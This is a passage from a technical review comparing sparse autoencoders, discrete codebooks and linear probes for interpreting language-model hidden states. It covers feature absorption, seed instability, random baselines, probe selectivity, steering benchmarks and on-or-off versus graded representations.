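Training can reward combining two directions into one feature. Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with L" and (0, 1) covers everything else about "lion", so the hidden state for "lion" is (1, 1). Representing it with both directions takes two active features with a total strength of 2. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same vector with a strength of about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower.

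The feature for L would still look easy to name, because every example that activated it, such as "lamp", "letter" and "large", would fit the description. But using it to detect words that start with L would miss every occurrence of "lion". The Arabic feature has a similar gap. It was inactive on five examples of "al-", the Arabic prefix for "the", and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those examples.

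Changing what the dictionary predicts doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Paulo and colleagues found about as much of it in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy.

A codebook that picks only one code would probably have this problem in an extreme form. If "lion" has its own code, that code will usually be the closest match, and the code for L can't be active at the same time. Picking eight codes makes room for both, but if the "lion" code already includes the L component, leaving out the L code frees a place for another code. The regular-expression test by Tamkin and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because it compares the precision of codes and neurons at the same recall. To find out, one would have to check whether narrower codes are active on the cases a code misses.

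### Different seeds, different features

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If SAEs recovered the model's own list of concepts, the seed would hardly affect which features they learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

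Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared features were harder to name on average, but some were still meaningful. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments unrelated to courts. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up hidden states rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

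SAEs trained with different seeds shared a smaller proportion of their features when they used TopK rather than an L1 penalty, and when their dictionaries were larger. Earlier work on smaller L1 SAEs had found more than 90% of features shared between seeds. Bricken and colleagues, who used L1, even found similar features in two separately trained transformers. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

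*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to worry less. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because they compared only decoder vectors and used a different model. Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

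Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the hidden state in every run, and only the individual directions changed. Suppose the region has three dimensions. One SAE might use the three axes, while another uses three different perpendicular directions, including (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). That direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so it counts as unshared, yet both sets of directions cover the same space. This overlap helps somewhat in finding out what information a layer holds, but names given to individual directions may not apply in another run.

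Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features that recurred across training runs. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. A researcher who can train several SAEs can therefore discard many of the unstable features with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

Codebooks probably depend on the seed too, since it affects which codes end up dead. But the ambiguity in the three-dimensional example should affect a single-code codebook less. Its code has to be close to the hidden state by itself, so there is no set of directions to replace with another that adds up to the same thing. When eight codes can be active, such replacements become possible again. HuBERT reports repeated clustering runs, but scores them by how well the units matched phonemes, and two runs could get the same score with different units. For trained-in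 codebooks, comparisons between seeds are harder to interpret, because a new seed may change how the network adapts as well as which codes it learns.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A good naming score doesn't prove that a network learned the feature, since features from an untrained network can score similarly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful with text. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of these features still overlapped with those from the trained version. The gap was clearer in small models.

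The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time. An SAE can then find a feature for "lion" or for a comma, and these are very easy to name. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while in the random ones it stayed low. They say that SAEs may still find something learned in trained models, but that an average naming score can't prove it.

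Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model. When they shuffled its weights, they found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. Their test of how features affect the output also partly addresses the result from random networks. There is no reason to expect random later layers to turn a feature for Arabic text into a prediction of more Arabic text, so a feature with this effect is evidence that the model learned something.

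Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The soft-frozen version averaged a naming score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training.

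That near-match is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen decoder has a lot of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to the direction it needs can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with that direction. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder also trains freely, and it determines when each feature is active, which is what the naming test checks. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the naming score did reflect the difference.

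Other tests distinguished less clearly between fully trained SAEs and partly random ones. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to detect each concept, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. The SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, presumably because a few of its many features happened to match the concepts. In a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that Paris is in without changing its language, the fully trained SAE scored about 0.73. The versions with a fully fixed part scored roughly 0.6, and the soft-frozen version did as well as the fully trained one or better.

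Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is good evidence against using reconstruction as a measure of success, although the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real concepts. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and suggest that any new design should have to beat the versions with random parts.

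A codebook fitted post hoc to a random transformer would probably be just as misleading, because it should find clusters of identical tokens and produce codes that are pure and easy to name. Tamkin and colleagues started some codebook models from random weights, but then trained the whole network, so those runs don't provide this baseline.

If the codes were fixed at random values, a post-hoc codebook with one active code would rebuild vectors very badly. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, the closest of 10,000 random codes typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. A trained-in codebook might work much better, because the earlier layers could learn to produce vectors close to particular codes and the later layers could learn what each code stands for.

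## Probe directions, and sparse features tested against them

When researchers already know which concept they want, they can fit a single direction to labelled examples without training a dictionary. That direction is also a demanding comparison for sparse features. If an SAE has found the concepts that a model represents, one or a few of its features should detect a labelled concept about as well as the fitted direction does.

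### Fitting a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means:

*w* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it)

A hidden state's score is its dot product with *w*. Logistic regression uses the same kind of score but turns it into a probability, then adjusts *w* and a constant *b* to fit the labels:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*w*·*h* − *b*))

*L* = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

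Here *y* is 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and training minimises the average of *L*.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the first number in a hidden state tracks sport and the second tracks French. The French examples are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the English ones are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The averages are (2, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 1). This direction weights sport as heavily as French because the French examples happened to be more about sport. The French example (1, 1) and the English example (2, 0) both score 2 along it, so no threshold separates the two languages.

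If *w* and *b* start at zero and each class has equally many examples, the first training step of logistic regression always moves *w* along the difference of means. But the tie between those two tokens keeps the loss high, so further training turns *w* towards (0, 1), which separates the languages perfectly.

The direction that detects a concept best may be the wrong one to add when steering. Suppose the model writes sport as (1, 0) and French as (0.7, 0.7). A French probe that ignores sport has to be at right angles to (1, 0), so it will be (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) to a hidden state adds French at strength 1.43 and subtracts sport at strength 1. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar point about SAEs, so they treat the decoder's vectors, not the encoder's, as the features' directions.

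### What high accuracy can't prove

A probe can learn the answers itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that is meant to recognise parts of speech but only learns that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb". Such a probe would score well on ordinary text without using any grammatical information the model had computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears, and relabels the whole text accordingly. A new probe then trains on the random labels. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

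selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, and much of its success could come from memorising words. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer a single direction to a more powerful classifier.

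Low selectivity doesn't always mean a probing method is poor, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets its answers by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that control tasks assume hidden states carry no information about the random labels, but they usually do, because they carry information about which word is present and each word has a fixed random label.

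High selectivity can also mislead, because a probe trained to detect French may have learned to detect sport instead. If the two are correlated in the data, the probe would still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which are unrelated to both sport and French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes a little too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property being tested.

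If researchers suspect a particular correlated concept, they can design a control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position exactly as informative as before. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. (AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

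The correlated concept is often one that nobody suspected. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

A probe's name reflects only what the person who labelled the data had in mind, and a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of. Reading the tokens on which a probe scores highest is an easy way to catch some of the wrong names.

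### Whether the model uses the direction

Later layers might not use even a correctly named probe direction, as with any other unit, so researchers also need to test it by steering or ablation. To ablate a direction *w*, scaled to length 1, they replace *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. Ablating (0, 1) from the token (3, 1) gives (3, 0), which removes French and leaves sport unchanged.

If changing the model's activations along a probe direction stops it from writing French, the model was using that direction or something else the change disturbed. If it keeps writing French, it may not have been using the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

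These tests don't correct a wrong label. Ablating the difference of means from the first example turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which lowers the values for French and sport by 2 each. The output might well change, but a researcher who trusted the label would attribute the whole effect to French when part of it came from sport. Measuring effects on other concepts at the same time helps reveal this error.

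*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, includes two that test sparse features against probes. One starts with a probe trained to classify people's professions, which has also learned to rely on gender because its training data was biased. The test sets the sparse features most relevant to gender to zero. If those features capture gender completely and little else, the probe should get better at classifying professions. The other test removes the features for one class and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while probes for the other classes don't.

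Karvonen and colleagues regard removal as a harder test than steering, since steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when many others also represent the concept. They focus on removing 20 features at a time, so a good result shows that a small group of features isolates a concept. This is a weaker claim than that a single feature matches its label. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

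### Detecting labelled concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of probes and sparse features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. Most results come from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For each text, they took the hidden state at the last token.

Their SAE method picks the *k* features whose average strength differs most between the two classes, then fits a logistic regression to those features alone, usually with *k* set to 16 or 128. The competing methods work on the hidden state itself and include ordinary logistic regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

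With more than a hundred datasets and several SAEs, some SAE probe will always do best on some dataset by luck. To allow for this, the team chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, then used it on the test data. They did this both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made overall performance very slightly worse.

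Plentiful data arguably suits ordinary probes, so the team also made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes still gave no meaningful improvement on average, although a short list of meaningful features should help most in these conditions because it leaves a probe with fewer wrong patterns to learn.

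Sparse features often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single sparse feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the test texts were translated into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't include this limitation, and anyone who scored the description on English text would miss it.

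The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes using only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. When the team instead used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the team also let ordinary probes combine tokens.

One result favours sparse features. CoLA is a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, a single sparse feature matched the vote much better than a logistic regression probe did. A probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors, and a sparse feature is less likely to because it existed before anyone looked at the labels. But the feature and the probe had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on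 the correctly labelled ones.

SAEs lose these comparisons, which is not too surprising. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information than it does, and the SAE is trained without the labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also finds a gap on artificial data where the true features are known. Logistic probes identified the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Quirks of real models can't explain this gap, so either the SAE's features don't quite match the true ones or its encoder makes mistakes about when they are present.

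*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to nameability. Its concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from published descriptions of sparse features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote passages containing each concept. The test data also included passages that used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise words. The table gives averages over four layers in two Gemma 2 models, along with the steering results discussed below.

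| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA finetuning | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering. LoRA finetunes a model by training only a small set of added weights.

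In the two rows for sparse features, picking a feature by its published description gave 0.695. Picking the feature that best matched 144 labelled examples gave 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. So the SAEs usually had a feature that detected the concept fairly well, and the first score was lower mostly because the descriptions led to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues also attribute at least part of the poor performance to the quality of the descriptions.

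A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so a high score in the table doesn't show that a method detects anything abstract. A flaw in the training data could also help every method that uses labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model being tested wrote those without it, so a probe could learn to recognise the author's style as well as the concept. The related-word passages in the test data would limit this benefit, because GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

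### Steering towards labelled concepts

AxBench's steering test uses each method to add a concept to the model's answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any zero makes the final score zero. A paragraph that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" would score zero on this test, but not in the keyword searches that Tamkin and colleagues used.

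Prompting the model to mention the concept worked far better than any of the fixed directions. Among those directions, good detection didn't reliably mean good steering. The logistic probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but it steered less than half as well, and worse than the sparse features. This could be because the probe learned to cancel out correlated concepts, as in the example of French and sport, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Similarly, choosing sparse features by their labels greatly improved detection but not steering.

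In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features for steering. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly change the output, and few do both. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, and list the 20 tokens with the highest values. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on these tokens. For the output score, they activate the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how likely the model then is to write one of the 20 tokens.

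One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the model collapsed into repeating "school". A later feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. An ordinary naming test would probably have ranked the "primary" feature above the hair feature.

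Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high output score. They took the other methods' scores from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse features, rerun with no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse features, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
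| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features did about three times as well as in the original test, but selection doesn't explain all of the improvement. At layer 31, three quarters of it appeared when the team repeated the test without selecting features. The team suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge could have caused this. The difference of means might also have improved in a rerun, but nobody reran it.

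The averages also cover different concepts, because discarding a feature removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the other methods are still averaged over all 500. The SAE's higher average therefore doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept. Still, the output score takes little compute and doesn't need labelled examples of the concept, so it is a sensible filter for anyone who plans to steer with an SAE.

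Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the feature descriptions and replaced them. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity across a post predicted the tag, then kept the 50 best matches that passed a mild output-score filter. On several forums, features named this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still worked better.

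These scores aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts and Stack Exchange tags are simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, which suggests that they are easier for any method. But on the rating for the concept alone, the features scored nearly as high as prompting, while features with their published descriptions scored far lower. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Together with AxBench's detection results, this is fairly strong evidence that bad descriptions caused much of the original failure.

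Both repairs have a drawback. SAEs are appealing partly because they don't need labelled data, but Jørgensen and Hansen rely on a large amount of it. A researcher with that many labels could fit a probe or finetune the model instead. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also combines SAEs with probes. It reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best strategy, and that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about as well. Used this way, a probe helps find relevant features that a simple ranking would miss.

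### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

All of these comparisons start with a list of concepts, which suits probes best. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful when the concept is unknown, meaning that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. A probe can test whether a headline mentions protests, but it can't discover what makes people click on headlines, because there is nothing to label until someone has proposed an answer. That answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise.

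Their main evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses, which the same five researchers developed. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, finds the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what affects the outcome. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using a topic model, or skipping the SAE and picking numbers directly from the text vectors. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

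Mistakes in a feature matter less when researchers use it only to find ideas to test. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests makes a poor filter, but a researcher can still label the headlines for protests directly and test whether protests predict clicks, without using the feature again. If the feature's description is wrong, the researcher wastes little more than one test.

SAEs can also suggest hypotheses about models. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which Lindsey and colleagues had a model write a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and by then a feature for "rabbit" was already active. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and intervention experiments supported that hypothesis. A probe could have tested for planning, but only after someone had thought of it.

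Kantamneni and colleagues are more doubtful. They found both the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT data and the errors in CoLA's labels by looking at sparse features. But they could reach both conclusions afterwards with logistic regression, by reading the examples on which the probe was most active or disagreed with the labels. They accept that SAEs have one advantage here, since sparse features can list cues separately, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix several.

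This seems right, but the defence still holds in a narrower form. Checking what a probe responds to is enough when one cue dominates, but a researcher needs a list of candidates when there are several cues or no labelled outcome. An SAE's list will have gaps, since SAEs trained with different random seeds find different features, so a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

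Like SAE features, codes come from unlabelled text, so they could suggest hypotheses in the same way. Of the methods that Peng and colleagues mention, topic models are probably the closest to a codebook, but they usually work from word counts or whole documents, so they offer little evidence about codes fitted to a model's hidden states.

### Adding codes to the contest

No published test seems to score codes, probe directions and sparse features on the same labelled concepts. The 113-task benchmark would need the least change to include codes, because it requires only a list of unit activations for each text. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already uses it as a fixed test to compare two SAEs, training probes on each SAE's best one, two and five features, and on the full hidden state. The paper also groups the tasks into 60 families of related concepts, so that similar tasks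 don't count as independent results.

To add codes to the comparison, a researcher could fit a post-hoc codebook to the same layer, mark each code as 1 (active) or 0 (inactive) for each text, and select the best codes on the training data, as for sparse features. A single code that is active on 60% of the texts with a concept and 5% of those without it has an AUC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.05)/2, or 0.775.

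Comparing the methods on the last token alone would probably put codes at a disadvantage, because a codebook that picks one code per token may pick one that represents only the final full stop. Counting a code as active if it appears anywhere in the text would make the comparison fairer, as long as the sparse features and probes can also use every token. A codebook trained into the model would need to be compared with separate probes, fitted to that finetuned model.

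AxBench would take more work. Its concepts come from descriptions of sparse features, so a codebook might have no code for many of them, and the researcher would have to use the labelled examples to match codes to concepts. Its steering test also uses 14 strengths for each direction, but a code has no strength to vary. The nearest substitute would be to vary how many active codes the topic code replaces, as Tamkin and colleagues did with their milder and stronger methods.

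## What on-or-off codes and graded directions can each express

Tamkin and colleagues deliberately designed codes to be either on or off, with no variation in strength. They contrast two views of how a network might represent a concept: as a direction, along which a hidden state can lie any distance, or as a point, a fixed vector that the network either adds or leaves out. SAEs and probes take the first view, and codebooks take the second.

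### The case for points

One complaint about directions is that a single direction can hold several concepts. A network could use the positive half of a direction for "hot" and the negative half for "cold". It could also divide a direction into more than two parts. Suppose a later layer computes *x*, 2*x* − 1 and 5*x* − 7 from the direction's strength *x* and acts on whichever is largest. The first is largest when *x* is below 1, the second when *x* is between 1 and 2, and the third when *x* is above 2. The layer would treat low, medium and high strengths as three separate signals, although a probe would output one number.

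A feature's activation strength is also ambiguous. If a feature is active at 0.52, higher than on 90% of inputs, it isn't clear whether the concept is present. A higher activation could mean that the text contains more of the concept or that the network's confidence in its presence is higher. A code is either chosen or not, so it needs no threshold.

Tamkin and colleagues also worry that weak activations could carry information that nobody has named. A code that isn't chosen adds nothing to the output, so it can't carry any. Their 2023 objection was to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which they said does not force weak features to be exactly zero. This was a little unfair even then, since an SAE with a ReLU does produce exact zeros, but such an SAE doesn't limit how many features can be weakly active. A TopK SAE keeps only *k* features and sets the rest to exactly zero, which removes much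 of the objection. The exact strengths of those *k* features can still carry unnamed information.

### Removing the strengths from sparse features

The obvious test is to train an SAE with no strengths at all. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* does this by replacing every positive strength with 1 after the TopK step:

*ŷ* = *D* Binarise(TopK(*Ex* + *c*)) + *b*

The result is close to a post-hoc codebook because the network stays frozen and the output is an unweighted sum of learned vectors plus a constant. It ranks units by dot product plus a bias, while Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks use cosine similarity.

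Most of the experiments used skip transcoders on the 135-million- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM2. Llama 3.1 described 100 features from each of four layers and judged the descriptions. In the smaller model, binary features matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer. But they raised the model's loss more, and some were active very often without any recognisable meaning. In one layer, the most frequently active binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Weighting each score by how often the feature was active removed the binary features' advantage and often reversed it.

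The researchers think information from the weak activations moved into these busy features. They suspect but can't prove that some mixing of meanings can't be removed. They advise against binary coders for most purposes.

Their results for the larger model fit this conclusion less well:

| Naming score (F1) | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection | 0.839 | 0.670 |
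| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary features do better even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run, and the continuous coder oddly has the same detection score with and without weighting. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise too quickly from the smaller model.

Binary features also detected labelled concepts surprisingly well. Averaged over the four layers, they scored 69.0 against 67.3 for continuous features before extra finetuning, and 69.5 against 67.6 after it. The paper's table shows them ahead in three of the four layers even before finetuning, although its text says they did worse until both had been finetuned. The differences are small for three training runs per version, but removing the strengths clearly didn't ruin detection.

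Making features binary also did not guarantee accurate names. One binary feature, named as a detector of "search" and similar words, had a perfect naming score, but it was inactive on another "Search" within one of its own examples. The random text used for scoring was too easy a test to reveal this error.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) discards even more information. It trains an SAE on the outputs of attention heads, then keeps only the index of the strongest feature, so each head's output becomes a single code. The aim is to find circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, and one code per head makes distinct behaviours easier to pick out. But if two features have strengths of 5.0 and 4.9, the weaker one is dropped, and a tiny change can switch which one is kept. This matters less for deciding which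 heads take part in a task than for describing everything a head contributes.

### Properties that come in degrees

Some properties, such as how positive a review is, seem to need a scale, which a single on-or-off code can't provide. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, but they suggest that a network could use several codes at once, spread them over nearby tokens, or have separate codes for different levels. They take the good performance of their codebook models as a sign that networks can represent such properties with on-or-off codes.

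This is weak evidence because the MLP blocks in their two main language models have no codebooks, so they can still pass on graded values. A better test would put codebooks everywhere information about a graded property could pass, then measure how many levels of that property the codes distinguish.

How a codebook chooses its codes also limits these replies. Three on-or-off units could share the direction for "positive" and switch on at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. A strength of 2.5 would then activate two of them, so the number of active units would be a rough measure of strength. A binary coder can do this by giving each unit a different bias, but a codebook that uses cosine similarity can't, because three codes with the same direction have the same cosine as each other at every strength.

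A feature's strength can affect which code is chosen only by changing the angle of the whole vector. If the first number in a hidden state measures how positive the text is and the second stands for French, then (1, 1) and (3, 1) are mildly and very positive French text, and their angles differ enough to get different codes. But (1, 0) and (3, 0) always get the same code because they have the same angle.

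Sparse features can also divide a scale into parts, much as discrete codes do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes "tiling", in which many features each respond to a small stretch of a continuous concept and only their joint activity gives the exact position. A researcher might then find separate features for "annoyed" and "furious", even though each feature can be active to different degrees.

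### Combinations of concepts

Combinations are a more serious problem for codebooks that choose one code per token, because each combination needs its own code. If a hidden state carries the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions, the codebook needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes, while an SAE needs only ten features. If each answer has four levels instead of two, the codebook needs over a million codes, and the SAE still needs ten features.

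This is the worst case, and rare concepts need fewer codes to cover most tokens. If each of the ten concepts is present on 5% of tokens, one code for "none", ten for single concepts and 45 for pairs would cover 98.8% of tokens. But real hidden states probably carry far more than ten concepts. With 100 concepts at the same rate, a token has five on average, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five from 100.

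Using several codes at once solves most of this problem. With ten codes active, a codebook of 20 is enough to represent the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, with a "yes" code and a "no" code for each. The "no" codes are needed because exactly *k* codes are always active. Without them, if *k* = 8, a token with three concepts would have five extra active codes, and a reader couldn't tell from the on-or-off values which of the eight mattered.

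Another worry is that when several codes are active at once, their meaning could lie in the combination. Tamkin and colleagues imagine codes 1 and 2 together meaning happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together meaning cars. They reply that choosing codes by cosine similarity is too simple to support very complicated schemes, and that sparse features could be combined in the same way. Both points are reasonable, but neither tests whether codes are combined like this. One could test it by replacing a single code in many different contexts and checking whether the effect depends on which other codes are active.

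The opposite failure, where one code represents several concepts, also occurs, for example in the later layers of the model trained on the 100-state machine. To address it, Tamkin and colleagues suggest using a larger codebook and letting the number of active codes vary from token to token, but they don't know whether this would be enough.

### Days of the week

The days of the week are a good case for points, because no single direction can represent them well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the hidden states for the seven days form a circle in calendar order. If a probe points from the centre towards Monday, its readings on an evenly spaced circle are:

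| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

The probe can identify Monday but confuses the other days in pairs. Seven codes or seven sparse features, one for each day, would avoid this.

It is less clear whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, but in Mistral 7B, "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation slightly towards its neighbours. This suggests that the circle might represent time continuously, in which case seven discrete points would not capture the positions between days.

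Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use its circle of weekdays as a continuous scale. They moved hidden states around the circle in an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large between days, so the model responded in steps. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours (about 1.2 minutes). A change of the same size in a direction off the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

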